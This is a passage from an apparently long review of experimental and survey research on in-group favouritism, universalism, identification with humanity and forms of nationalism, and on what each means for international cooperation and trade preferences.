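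These findings look hard to square with the uniform bias in the 42-nation experiment. The table compares the designs.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Foreign partners | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | 18,411 in 42 nations | Prisoner's dilemma | Four each, from a list of 16 nations | Compatriots against all other partners |
| Dorrough and Glöckner | 1,200 in 6 nations | Prisoner's dilemma | From the other five nations | One nationality against another |
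| Clemens and colleagues | 6,182 in 25 nations | Dividing money with a recipient | From all of the other 24 nations | One nationality against another |

Most of the conflict arises because the two teams compared different things. People can treat compatriots better than the average foreigner and still treat some foreigners much better than others. The 16 nations in Romano's experiment included both Kenya, whose citizens did well in the later study, and the United States, whose citizens did badly. Averaging such nations could make it seem that people treat foreigners like partners of unknown nationality, even if they treat hardly any single nationality that way. The experiment also had little data on particular rivals. For example, if the software drew nations evenly, the Pakistani participants together made only about 100 decisions about Indians.

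The type of game probably isn't the main explanation, because Dorrough and Glöckner also used a prisoner's dilemma but found large differences between nationalities. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, which covers five studies of groups in real conflicts, similarly reports that people's parochialism depended on which outgroup they faced.

An experiment's design probably affects how many people show the bias. The University of Cologne reports that almost 90% of participants gave more to compatriots than to foreigners, compared with 48% in the reanalysis of Romano's data. A nationality label that keeps changing over 150 choices draws a lot of attention to nationality. Having that many choices also averages out random variation, which would have hidden some people's preferences in the shorter experiment.

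### Caring about compatriots or expecting more from them

*The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* sets out psychologists' two main explanations for this kind of favouritism. The social identity approach attributes it to a preference, with people placing more value on good outcomes for members of their own group. The theory of bounded generalized reciprocity attributes it mainly to people's beliefs. On this theory, people help group members because they expect help in return from someone in the group, not necessarily the person they helped, and want to keep a good reputation there.

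If people are reluctant to cooperate because they expect foreigners to cheat, inspections and penalties in international agreements could remove much of the problem, but they would do little to persuade someone who doesn't much care what happens to foreigners.

In Romano's game, nobody could earn more by giving, whatever they expected. A participant who gave *g* units and received a gift of *h* from the partner ended with

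10 − *g* + 2*h*,

and *g* had no effect on *h*, because neither player saw the other's decision. Expectations could matter only to people who wanted to match a partner's generosity, or who were following a habit from everyday life, where generosity often does come back.

Participants did expect more from compatriots. In the researchers' statistical models, the coefficient for favouring compatriots is 0.29, and the indirect effect through expectations is 0.06. If the two are comparable, expectations account for about a fifth of the bias. However, the researchers asked about expectations after each decision, so participants who had just been generous to a compatriot may have justified it by claiming to expect generosity in return.

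Romano and colleagues also tested whether people favour compatriots to look good. They told participants that they would publish half of their decisions online and keep the rest private. Participants gave more to all partners when their decisions were public, and the bias towards compatriots stayed about the same. This is only weak evidence against the reputation theory, because the website identified people only by a four-character nickname and compatriots had no more reason to read it than anyone else. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) likewise found that concern for reputation increased cooperation across societies.

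The trust game can also separate the two explanations. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. How much the first player sends depends partly on whether they expect the second to be honest. The second player has nothing further to gain in the game, so the amount they return is a better guide to how much they care about the other person or about fairness.

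In *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2024), Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues used this game with 3,236 people in 17 societies to test two theories about who discriminates. Social identity theory predicts that people who identify strongly with their nation will favour compatriots more, and they did. The material security theory predicts that people who feel protected by good institutions will rely less on their own group and so discriminate less. But people who considered their national institutions trustworthy and benevolent favoured compatriots more.

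Neither result shows whether preferences or expectations are responsible. Someone attached to Poland may care more about Poles and also think them more honest. People who trust their country's courts may trust anyone who has to answer to those courts, which would be an expectation, or they may simply like everything about their country. The result on trust also seems to conflict with that of Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, who found more favouritism in countries with less effective governments. Both can be true, since one compares individuals' opinions and the other compares countries. But together with Romano's null result, they give little reason to expect that better national institutions alone would make people more generous to foreigners.

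Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, reviewed the earlier experiments and found it unclear how much preferences and beliefs each contributed. The later work by Clemens and colleagues makes a stronger case for preferences, because participants favoured compatriots even when the recipient could not respond to their choice. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's finding that generous people discriminated more than selfish ones in most countries also suggests a role for preferences, since selfish people give little to anyone and so have less room to favour compatriots.

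Expectations still matter, and they may be easier to change because they are often wrong. In a worldwide study by the Frankfurt financial research institute SAFE (2026) and two universities, 69% of participants were willing to cooperate. The Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans* reports that participants expected only 47% of their fellow citizens to do so. People that pessimistic about their compatriots could well be too pessimistic about foreigners. Accurate information would not help every nationality, though. In Dorrough and Glöckner's experiment, it would have improved the reputation of Israelis and damaged that of the Japanese.

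### Universalism in 60 countries

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, removed reciprocity by asking people to divide money they could not keep. Universalism here means altruism that depends little on whether the other person belongs to one's own group. The survey covered about 64,000 people in 60 countries, which hold 85% of the world's population. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or an equivalent adjusted for national income, between a random stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. They were told to assume that both strangers had the same standard of living.

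On average across countries, respondents gave 37.5% to the stranger from anywhere and 62.5% to the compatriot. Cappelen and colleagues show how to convert such a division into a relative weight, assuming that each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Under one standard version of that assumption, the average division implies that people value a foreigner's gain at 37.5/62.5, or 0.6, of a compatriot's. In the earlier public goods game, someone would support paying if this fraction were above one third with two countries, or above about 0.63 with ten. The average respondent would therefore support paying with two countries and narrowly oppose it with ten.

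This is only a rough guide, because respondents were not giving up anything of their own and few people may hold the average view. Across all the survey's questions, which also covered family, friends and neighbours, respondents split equally in half of their decisions and gave everything to the person closer to them in 15%.

To test whether people favour compatriots because they think them more deserving, the researchers told some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people. This made no significant difference. Asking some respondents to do what was morally right reduced the amount for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so many people who favour compatriots seem to believe that they ought to.

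Relative to the average gap, differences between countries were about the same size in both studies, although Cappelen and colleagues describe them as large and Romano and colleagues as very small. In the universalism survey, the gap between the compatriot's share and the other stranger's averaged 25 percentage points, with a standard deviation across countries of about 10.6, or 42% of the average. In Romano's experiment, the 42 national gaps averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, or 41%, though some of that variation is sampling noise. People within a country also differ far more than countries do. In the universalism survey, nationality explained only 8.4% of the variation in the overall measure.

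People in richer countries were no more universalist towards foreigners than people in poorer ones. Women and younger people were more universalist in almost all countries. University graduates were more universalist than others in rich Western countries, but less so in low- and middle-income countries, so more education won't necessarily make people everywhere care more about foreigners.

Respondents who gave more to the stranger from anywhere were also more likely to want their government to focus on the global poor and the global environment, and less likely to want a strong military. These relationships were modest. On a four-point scale, support for helping the global poor was 0.17 points higher among respondents who split equally than among those who gave that stranger nothing, and support for protecting the global environment was 0.12 points higher. In low- and middle-income countries,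 universalism explained very little of people's political views.

Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions. In 11% of decisions, respondents gave less to the person closer to them. Those who gave most to distant strangers in this way were less likely to say they had recently helped a stranger, which is the opposite of what we would expect. The researchers concluded that many of these answers were the wrong way round and reversed them for 6.8% of respondents. The uncorrected data give similar results. The main exception is the finding that people who had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist, which is statistically significant only in the corrected data.

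### From small gifts to foreign policy

Participants in these experiments never had to give up much. The largest bonus they could earn in Froehlich's study was $6. A meta-analysis of 212 experiments, which both Romano and Cappelen cite, found as much favouritism with hypothetical money as with real payments, but that is only weak evidence about large sums. A carbon tax can cost a household far more than 25 minutes' pay, and people might favour compatriots more when the sacrifice is larger. There is some evidence that the choices reflect real behaviour. In an earlier American study by Enke and others, people who made more universalist choices gave less to local charities and more to national or international ones.

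Online samples are another weakness, especially in poorer countries. Only 24% of Romano's Pakistani participants were women, and people who join survey panels there are probably more educated than their compatriots. The effect on the results is unclear, because more educated people favoured compatriots less in Romano's experiment, but graduates in poorer countries were less universalist in Cappelen's survey. Cappelen and colleagues reached a broader public by having interviewers call random telephone numbers in most countries.

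Giving money to one foreigner also differs from supporting a treaty, which can make each country's contribution depend on the others' and may benefit the contributor's own compatriots. Games with a worldwide group account are more like a treaty, because everyone in the group shares the proceeds.

Still, how citizens of different countries treat one another seems related to how their governments behave. Clemens and colleagues found that people were more generous towards each other when their nations voted similarly in the UN General Assembly, and less generous when their nations had a history of armed conflict. The University of Cologne suggests that distrust among citizens can limit what leaders can agree to. But people may also learn whom to dislike from their governments' quarrels, or a shared culture may make both citizens and governments friendlier. The low generosity towards American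 and Chinese recipients in 2023 may have been as much a result of poor relations as a cause.

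## Whether identifying with humanity increases contributions to global public goods

In 2006 and 2007, the business scholar Nancy Buchan, the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer and several colleagues ran a public goods game with about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. People who identified strongly with the world gave more to a worldwide account, but it is much less certain that they did so because of that identification.

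### The nested game

Each participant received ten tokens for each of three decisions. A token was worth 50 US cents, adjusted for local prices. In the first decision, participants divided the tokens between a personal account and a local account shared with three other people from the same area. In the second, they could also give to a national account with 12 members. In the third, a world account replaced the national one. Its members were the participant's local group and two groups of four from other countries. Economists call such a game nested because the smaller group is part of the larger one.

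The researchers doubled the tokens in the local account and tripled those in the world account, then divided each account equally among its members. One token therefore had these effects:

| Account | Multiplier | Members | Return to the giver | Return to all members together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| World | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | 3 |

The national account worked like the world account. As in the simpler public goods game, each participant earned the most by keeping everything. Each would end with 10 tokens if everyone kept everything, 20 if everyone gave to the local account, and 30 if everyone gave to the world account.

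Moving a token from the local account to the world account reduces the four local people's combined payoff by 1 token and raises the eight foreigners' combined payoff by 2. Someone who cared equally about everyone in her local group, herself included, would move it if she valued a foreigner's gain more than half as much as an equal gain to someone in that group.

If people care about their group's total payoff, Shayo's model predicts that a participant who identifies with the world will give to the world account when γ, the weight she puts on her group's success, is above 0.375, because she loses 0.75 for each token she gives and the 12 members together gain 2. A participant who identifies only with her town will give to the local account when γ is above 0.5. She will never give to the world account, because the townspeople together get back only the one token she put in, and she loses 0.75.

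### What global identification predicts

In 2009, Buchan and colleagues reported that participants in more globalized countries gave more to the world account on average. Six countries are too few to establish such a pattern, but individuals with more international connections also gave more. The researchers measured these connections with 30 questions about how often participants used things like email and whether they used them to reach people locally, nationally or worldwide.

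The researchers also asked participants how strongly they felt attached to their local community, their nation and "the world as a whole", how strongly they defined themselves as members of each, and how close they felt to the other members. On average, participants in all six countries identified least with the world.

These questions resemble part of the Identification with All Humanity scale, the most common measure of global identification, which Sam McFarland and colleagues published in 2012. It asks people how they feel about their community, their compatriots and "all humans everywhere". Later researchers found that the answers about humanity fall into two groups, a felt bond with all humans and a concern for their welfare. A correlation between concern and helping is not very surprising, since the two are nearly the same thing. Buchan's team asked only about the bond, which makes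 their results more informative. But they could not tell whether participants took "the world as a whole" to mean all people or the whole planet, including animals.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011) reported that global identification predicted giving to the world account even after accounting for people's expectations about others. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer's 2023 reanalysis of the same experiment, found that participants with the highest possible global identification gave 1.77 more of their ten tokens to the world account than those with the lowest (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.55). A difference of a quarter of the identification scale would correspond to only about 0.4 tokens.

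People who identified with the world also expected others to give more. In a separate analysis of the world account, these expectations accounted for 0.63 tokens (40%) of the total effect of 1.57 tokens, leaving 0.94 tokens that they did not explain. As in Romano's experiment, this division is approximate, because people's expectations may partly result from their own generosity. Strong identifiers overestimated others' contributions to the world account in particular, so some might give less once they saw what others actually gave.

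The relationship between global identification and giving to the world account was strongest in Iran and not detectable in Russia. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer found in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (2018) that the relationship was generally stronger in less globalized countries. These differences are uncertain because each country had fewer than 200 usable answers.

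### Giving to neighbours and compatriots

Some political scientists treat national and global identity as substitutes, which implies that people who feel like citizens of the world care less about their town or country. The 2023 paper tested this with the local and national accounts. The table shows how many more tokens people at the top of each identity scale gave than people at the bottom, holding constant the other two identities and characteristics such as age and income.

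| Identification with | Local account | National account | World account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local community | +0.34 | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| The nation | −1.34 | +0.22 | −0.36 |
| The world | +1.34 | +1.28 | +1.77 |

Of the nine figures, only the three for identification with the world and the −1.34 for the nation are statistically significant. People who identified with the world therefore gave more to their neighbours and compatriots as well as to foreigners.

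Shayo's model can explain the bottom row, because neighbours and compatriots are part of humanity. But it also predicts that people who identify with their nation will give more to the national account and, since their neighbours are compatriots, to the local account. They did not give more to either. National identification on its own had no clear relationship with giving. The relationship turned negative only when Grimalda and colleagues compared people with equal global identification, so the negative figure doesn't mean that patriots are less generous to their neighbours.

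One explanation is that the questions about the world partly measure general kindness, since kind people may both feel close to all humans and give more to everybody. Kindness can't easily explain the whole result, because the figures for the national and world accounts are already adjusted for how much each person gave in the first, purely local decision. Still, global identification predicted giving to compatriots about as well as giving to a mostly foreign group. People who identify with the world may therefore be more willing to contribute to large groups of strangers, wherever those strangers live.

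Overall, participants did not give significantly more to the national account than to the world account, although people favoured compatriots in the two-person games. A third of the world account's members were the participant's own neighbours, which may have made national parochialism harder to detect.

In Iran and Russia, participants even gave slightly more to the world account than to the national one, though the difference was not statistically significant in either country. Brewer's *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion* suggests that they had little trust in their countries' institutions and that national identity could not make up for it. Because the differences were not significant, these data are weak support for that explanation.

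Buchan, Jeong and Ward, in *Local Reasons to Give Globally* (2017), a smaller study in South Korea and the United States, again found that people who identified more with the world gave more to a worldwide group, even after accounting for local identification. The whole statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation in giving. Local and global identification were correlated only among people who said they valued helping others. The evidence for this condition is thin (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers measured everything at one time.

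### When a local option competes with a global one

The third decision in the six-country game always included a local account, so it could not show how much that account reduced giving to the world. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani tested this online with 171 groups of six players, after publicly preregistering their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each group formed a fictional region called Allshire, made up of two towns of three players.

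In each of 20 rounds, every player received one coin to keep or invest. If at least four players invested in the regional pot, all six received 2 coins each. In some groups, players could also invest in their town's pot, which paid its three members 2 coins each if at least two of them invested. If too few players invested in a pot, it paid nothing and the investors lost their coins.

Adding the town pots cut the share of coins invested in the region from 68.1% to 44.7%. Groups reached the regional target in 43.2% of rounds with the town pots, compared with 71.4% without them. Players kept about the same share of their coins in both cases, so they had not become more selfish, but they divided their investments between the pots and often missed both targets. On average they earned 32.4 coins with the town pots and 34.6 without them, even though the town pots gave them an extra way to earn.

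The result partly reflects the difficulty of coordinating. Two investors in each town could pay everyone 2 coins, as could four regional investors. Either way, the group ended up with 14 coins, including the 2 kept by the players who did not invest. The best outcome, worth 18 coins, required four players to fill the regional pot and the other two to fill one town's pot, so the players had to settle, without talking, which town would get the extra money. The experiment therefore does not show that people prefer a local good to a clearly better global one. When the researchers raised the regional payment from 2 coins to 2.5, regional investment recovered to 60.7%, and almost all the increase came from reduced investment in the town pots.

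Pilgrim and colleagues also measured identification before the game and after every fifth round. Players dragged a circle labelled "Me" towards a circle for each group, which gave a score from 0 to 100. Before the first round, the average scores were about 90 for Allshire and 93 for the player's own town. The researchers had just invented these places, so some players may have given high scores because they were going along with the exercise. Still, players who felt closer to Allshire than to their town were somewhat more likely to invest in the region in the first round.

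Cooperation and identification then changed together. Identification with Allshire rose by about 2 points for each extra regional target a group met, relative to groups that met fewer, and success in the town pot was also associated with stronger identification with the town. As cooperation declined over the 20 rounds, identification with all the groups declined too. The researchers interpret this as a loop in which people contribute to groups they identify with, and success strengthens that identification. If that is right, a few early failures could weaken the identification that later cooperation depends on.

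One result casts doubt on the second half of the loop, in which success strengthens identification with the region. The researchers decided which groups had town pots, and the groups without them met the regional target far more often. If success alone strengthened identification, players in those groups should have come to identify more with Allshire, but an exploratory analysis found that town pots made no difference to regional identification. Some groups may have happened to contain more cooperative people, who both met the targets and felt closer to the group. The town pots did make players feel less close to the other town, perhaps because they now saw it as a competitor.

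Removing the town pots raised regional investment by 23 percentage points. In the six-country game, the people who identified most with the world gave it 18 percentage points more of their tokens than those who identified least. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but changing the available options seems to affect contributions at least as much as moving from the weakest to the strongest identification with the world. Governments can't ban towns from building flood defences to make people spend more on cutting emissions, but they may be able to raise the return on global contributions, for instance by matching what other countries pay.

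This experiment may exaggerate how readily people cooperate at the larger scale. The players came from Western countries. In addition, one coin often decided whether a group of six reached its target, whereas a single household's emissions will never determine whether the world meets a climate target.

### Experiments that try to change identification

Brewer herself points out that the six-country team measured identities and did not try to change them. The 2018 paper found that the data fit better with the idea that international connections strengthen global identification, which then increases giving, than with alternatives based on general generosity. But some other trait could still make people both identify with the world and give. To test the effect of identification, researchers need to change it in randomly chosen people and see whether their giving changes too.

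Some early laboratory results were encouraging. In 1984 Roderick Kramer and Brewer had groups of six draw money from a shared pool that was running out. Each group included people from two social categories, such as students and older residents. People cut back more when the instructions stressed something all six had in common, such as living in the same area, than when they stressed the two categories. In a follow-up, Brewer told some participants that their own subgroup had been taking a lot. Those participants took an average of 3.46 units if the instructions had stressed the common identity and 5.20 if they had stressed the subgroups.

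Living in the same area is very different from belonging to humanity, and later attempts to activate a common identity had mixed results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2010) reminded students at two American universities of either their ethnicity or their school. The ethnic reminder made Asian students favour their own group more but had no effect on white students. The school reminder reduced Asian students' bias in a game where players gained by coordinating.

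Montinari, Ploner and Rattini (2026), in *Identity and Cooperation in Multicultural Societies*, had 390 pupils in Bologna play a public goods game in groups that mixed natives and immigrants. Stressing that they all belonged to the same school had no detectable effect. Asking them to think about their families' different origins raised the native pupils' contributions by about 13%. The researchers did not preregister the study, so the positive result needs replicating. Still, it suggests that people sometimes cooperate more when their differences are acknowledged than when they are told they are all the same.

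Identification with humanity is hard to change. *Attempts to Impact Global Citizenship Identification* (Reysen, Katzarska-Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 experiments that all failed to raise it. In one, 373 students read either about "Spaceship Earth", on which all humans share a fate, or about how a thermometer works. On a seven-point scale, the first group averaged 4.67 for identification with global citizens and the second 4.59. Other participants put their hands in iced water, sat in front of a mirror or saw words like "peace" and "global" too briefly to notice them. The team also tried an Earth Day flag, since earlier research had found that an American flag in the room could make people more nationalistic.

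The researchers deliberately collected their unsuccessful experiments, so these 11 failures are not a fair sample of all such attempts. Some were also too small to detect a modest effect. The mirror experiment, for example, had 67 participants, and its result was in the expected direction. But Reysen and colleagues concluded from the wider research, including successful experiments, that it is easier to lower global citizenship identification than to raise it.

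*Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* (Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments, run during the pandemic with 675 people in total, that also measured behaviour. In the first experiment, students looked at a picture of the Earth for 30 seconds, then wrote for three minutes about what they had in common with people all over the world. A control group looked at a drawing made of shapes and wrote about triangles. Across the two experiments, the exercise strengthened the felt bond with humanity by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. It did not increase concern for humanity, intentions to wear masks and keep a distance, or willingness to do a tedious task that raised money for face masks.

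In an earlier experiment, which Sparkman and colleagues used to plan their own, a similar prompt raised concern for humanity by 0.41 standard deviations and donations to a local charity by 0.43. Their later experiment therefore at least partly failed to replicate the earlier one, although the two teams measured different behaviour. Their result also contrasts with surveys from the pandemic. In *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, for example, identification with humanity was a better predictor of what people said they would do than identification with their nation or community.

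The surveys and the failed experiments could both be right. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in identification increases helping by 0.3 standard deviations. A prompt that raises identification by 0.25 standard deviations would then increase helping by only 0.075. To detect an effect that small reliably, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group, several times as many as Sparkman and colleagues had in total. Their result therefore doesn't show that global identification has no effect on behaviour, though it is much stronger evidence that a few minutes of thinking about humanity does little to change it. Policies meant to build wider identities over years might do more.

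Even a prompt that increases giving might not work through identity. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* (2026) found that people gave more to an international cause after a cue that drew their attention to global needs, and less after one that drew it to local needs. In a field experiment with 105,000 donors, an appeal that mentioned fellow donors was meant to increase giving but reduced it by 33%. The researchers think the appeal reminded people of needs close to home. A picture of the Earth could likewise bring distant people's needs to mind without making anyone identify more with humanity. Donors might then forget those needs as soon as something else caught their attention.

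## Which forms of national attachment reduce support for international cooperation

In a 2013 survey, about 70% of Norwegians and about 70% of Americans agreed that their own country is better than most others. Researchers often use this question to measure nationalism in the psychological sense, yet the two countries act very differently abroad. Powers (2022), in *Nationalisms in International Politics*, suggests that Norwegians express their sense of superiority through foreign aid, whereas many studies link nationalism in the United States to support for using force.

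Power may explain part of the difference. Norway could not dominate its neighbours even if its citizens wanted it to, and surveys in the United States, China and Russia suggest that people are more hawkish when they feel their state is strong. Comparing people within one country largely avoids this problem. The sociologists Bart Bonikowski and Paul DiMaggio grouped Americans by their answers to the 2004 General Social Survey. One group, more than 20% of the sample, strongly believed in American superiority but also took pride in democracy and in the equal treatment of groups. These "creedal" nationalists were more opposed to pursuing American interests at the risk of war than at least one other group of nationalists was.

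A 2019 Chinese experiment, which Powers also describes, separates nationalism from hawkishness more directly. A video about China's struggle against foreign enemies made participants more nationalistic and more supportive of a hard line in territorial disputes. A video about the country's strong economy also made them more nationalistic, but not more militaristic. The first video's focus on enemies may have increased support for a hard line more than the nationalism it produced did.

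### Attachment and chauvinism

It may help to measure the parts of national feeling separately, since its overall strength predicts so little. In *Attachment to the Nation and International Relations*, Herrmann, Isernia and Segatti (2009) used national surveys in Italy and the United States to distinguish attachment to the nation from chauvinism, which is close to nationalism as defined here, and from the belief that only people of a certain culture belong. In both countries, people more attached to the nation showed less support for military options and more for international cooperation. The researchers also asked about working with the United Nations to contain Iran's nuclear programme and to deal with the humanitarian crisis in Darfur, Sudan. They concluded that the benefits of attachment depend on limiting chauvinism and cultural exclusion.

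Huddy and Del Ponte (2019), in *National Identity, Pride, and Chauvinism*, similarly found that national pride went with more support for globalization and chauvinism with less. This included attitudes to protectionism and immigration.

These results are easy to misread, because people who are attached to their country are also more likely to be chauvinistic. Suppose patriotism and nationalism have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that opposition to some treaty has a correlation of 0.4 with nationalism and 0.1 with patriotism. A regression that includes both attitudes then gives patriotism a coefficient of

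(0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.13,

and nationalism one of 0.47. Patriots as a whole are slightly more opposed to the treaty than other people, but among people who are equally nationalistic, the patriots are less opposed.

Suppose a government campaign makes people one standard deviation more patriotic and, as a side effect, half a standard deviation more nationalistic. If the coefficients are causal, opposition to the treaty rises by about 0.10 (−0.13 + 0.5 × 0.47), even though patriotism has a negative coefficient. A finding like Herrmann's is therefore a reason to promote patriotism only if a government can do so without also promoting nationalism.

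The coefficient for patriotism also depends on how strongly patriotism correlates with nationalism. With the correlation of 0.28 that Kosterman and Feshbach found, it would be only −0.01 in this example. Researchers who use different scales, or who survey countries where the two attitudes overlap more, can therefore disagree about whether patriotism helps even if people's opinions are the same.

Nationalism scales can also include the attitudes they are used to explain. Powers criticises research on the Iraq war that defined nationalism partly as a desire to dominate other nations and then used it to explain support for the war. If the definition includes hostility, a link with hawkish policies is unsurprising. Even Kosterman and Feshbach's item about other countries making their governments more like America's is close to a foreign policy opinion. Chauvinists probably do dislike international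 cooperation, but part of that finding follows from how researchers identify chauvinists.

### Nations as families and nations of equals

Powers tries to avoid this circularity by asking what people think members of their nation owe one another, which needn't involve foreigners. She draws on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory, which describes a few basic patterns that people use to organise their relationships. Her argument relies mainly on two of them.

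People who imagine the nation as a united family expect its members to be alike in ancestry, religion, culture or belief in the same national story. Powers calls this "unity". They look after each other, but they draw a sharp line between themselves and outsiders and distrust compatriots who don't conform. They treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, so they tend to exaggerate foreign threats and want to respond with overwhelming force.

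Other people imagine the nation as a community of equals, more like friends or colleagues. They expect fairness and reciprocity from fellow citizens but tolerate a good deal of difference. Powers argues that they apply the same rule to foreigners, cooperating with those who cooperate and responding to attacks in proportion. They may be just as convinced that their nation is superior, and may even think so because it treats people equally.

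Both ideas can exist in the same country. John Jay, an American founder, described his compatriots as a united people with the same ancestors, language and religion. After the 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, Barack Obama appealed to the principle that everyone is equal before God and the law, and asked Americans not to treat ordinary foreigners as enemies.

Powers first used an invented country, Fredonia, to test whether these ideas affect foreign policy views. American participants imagined they were typical Fredonians. Some read and wrote about how united Fredonians were, others about how much Fredonians valued equality, and a control group received neither description. Participants then rated how superior Fredonia was to other countries and decided how it should respond as a territorial dispute with a neighbour, Rusburg, escalated in stages.

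In the unity group, participants who thought Fredonia was superior were more willing to escalate and more militaristic in general. Strong nationalists in the equality group were less hawkish than those in the unity group. The effect of believing in national superiority therefore depended on what participants had read about the nation.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Powers assigned the descriptions at random, but participants rated Fredonia's superiority only after reading them. The descriptions may have affected who counted as a strong nationalist, so the strong nationalists in the two groups may have already differed before the experiment. Participants were also playing a role, and those who had just written about how fair Fredonians are had a strong hint about how a Fredonian should behave.

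In the second experiment, which dealt with a real country, a national sample of Americans read what appeared to be an extract from a history textbook. It presented either unity or equality as the foundation of American identity, and participants then wrote about why the description was a good one. Nationalists who had read about unity were more militaristic and favoured a harder line on China than those who had read about equality. But in the questions about Russia and the terrorist group ISIS, where an adversary had directly attacked the United States or its allies, nationalists in both groups supported military action.

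So equality seems to matter most when a rival is a possible threat but hasn't yet attacked. That would make it useful in negotiations, though an idea of the nation picked up from a textbook extract minutes earlier may not last. Both experiments also measured willingness to fight, and people who are unwilling to fight aren't necessarily willing to cooperate. Someone who doesn't want a confrontation with China may still refuse to pay for a global public good that benefits China.

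### Security cooperation in Europe

Powers used surveys from the European Union to test support for cooperation itself. Here the group is Europe, so the foreigners are also fellow members. Powers predicted that people who think of Europe as a family would be less keen on working together. She reasoned that in a continent as varied as Europe, some members will always lack what is supposed to unite the family, and people are reluctant to rely on those members for their own security. Her example is the European Defence Community, a plan from the early 1950s for a joint army. French leaders had supported European unity, but they backed out because they did not trust the Germans as equal partners and did not want to give up a distinctively French institution.

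Powers used surveys from 16 EU member states in 2007 and 2009 that had asked people what being European means, because she could not assign ideas of Europe at random. She used the answers to measure how far each person saw Europe in terms of unity and how far in terms of equality. She compared these scores with people's trust in other Europeans and their support for a single EU foreign policy and a European army, accounting for national attachment, political ideology, education and general trust in others.

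People who emphasised equality were more trusting and more supportive of both policies, while those who emphasised unity were less trusting and less supportive. Support for a single foreign policy was nearly five times as strongly associated with emphasising equality as with simply identifying as European. Surveys of all 28 member states in 2014 and 2019 supported the main findings. Political and other elites tended to see Europe in terms of equality, which may help explain why they have often supported integration more than the public has.

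These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. The EU presents itself as a union of democratic and equal members, so people who already like it may repeat that description when a survey asks what being European means. People who dislike it may prefer to define being European by Christianity or ancestry. The experiments make it more plausible that such ideas have some effect, but they concerned conflict with outsiders, not cooperation among Europeans.

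A review in E-International Relations calls Powers's distinction "old wine in new bottles" because it resembles the older one between ethnic nationalism, which bases belonging on ancestry and culture, and civic nationalism, which bases it on citizenship and shared institutions. Some scholars had already argued that civic nationalisms are less prone to war. But the two distinctions aren't identical. Someone who thinks every citizen must hold the same political values has a civic idea of the nation but still demands conformity. Powers also applies her categories to individuals, whereas the older labels often described whole countries, as if everyone in a country shared the same idea of it.

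The reviewer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Powers mostly leaves out two of the four patterns in Fiske's theory, market exchange and hierarchy. Hierarchy seems too important to omit from a theory of how nations treat each other. Many nationalists see the world as a ranking in which their country belongs near the top, and people who think this way react very differently from others to agreements that benefit both sides.

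### Trade deals and relative gain

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested those reactions directly. In December 2013, they told 2,350 Americans about a trade policy. In one version, the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them. In another, the reverse happened, and in a third, both countries gained jobs. They also varied the number of jobs. They had measured participants' general attitudes about two months earlier, so those questions were unlikely to influence responses to the policy.

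Participants cared a great deal about American jobs. Support for the policy was 69% higher when the United States gained. Only 22% supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad.

On a simple calculation, anyone who valued a foreign job at more than a thousandth of an American one should have supported the policy, and Cappelen's survey implied an average weight of about 0.6. Most people probably don't apply a fixed weight to foreigners' interests. Sharing out a windfall, as in that survey, is different from taking a job away from a compatriot, and many of Mutz and Kim's participants said that a country should look after its own people first. An agreement on a global risk may therefore be much less popular than people's generosity in experiments suggests if it creates visible losers at home.

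Belief in national superiority made the preference for Americans stronger. People were more likely to strongly favour a policy that helped only Americans than one that helped only the partner, and this gap was about seven times as large among those who believed most strongly in American superiority as among those who believed in it least. But even people who rejected this belief favoured their compatriots somewhat.

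To find out whether people also want their country to do better than its partner, Mutz and Kim compared the two versions in which the United States gained. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 when the partner gained jobs and 2.74 when it lost them. The averages were close because two groups cared about the partner's outcome in opposite ways, and their responses roughly cancelled out.

The difference depended on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much a person prefers some groups to rank above others. People below the median on this measure liked the policy better when both countries gained, while people above it liked the policy better when the partner lost. The second group resembles the citizen in the earlier model who values her nation's lead. People who saw trade as zero-sum, with one country's gain being another's loss, also preferred the policy that hurt the partner.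 The two attitudes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03.

The terms of the deal also changed how much people thought about nationality. Mutz and Kim asked participants what they had been thinking and sorted the answers.

| What participants read | Comments favouring Americans or disparaging foreigners | Comments favouring foreigners or disparaging Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The United States loses jobs and the partner gains | 52.8% | 9.8% |
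| The United States gains jobs and the partner loses | 35.2% | 19.2% |
| Both gain jobs | 23.1% | 22.4% |

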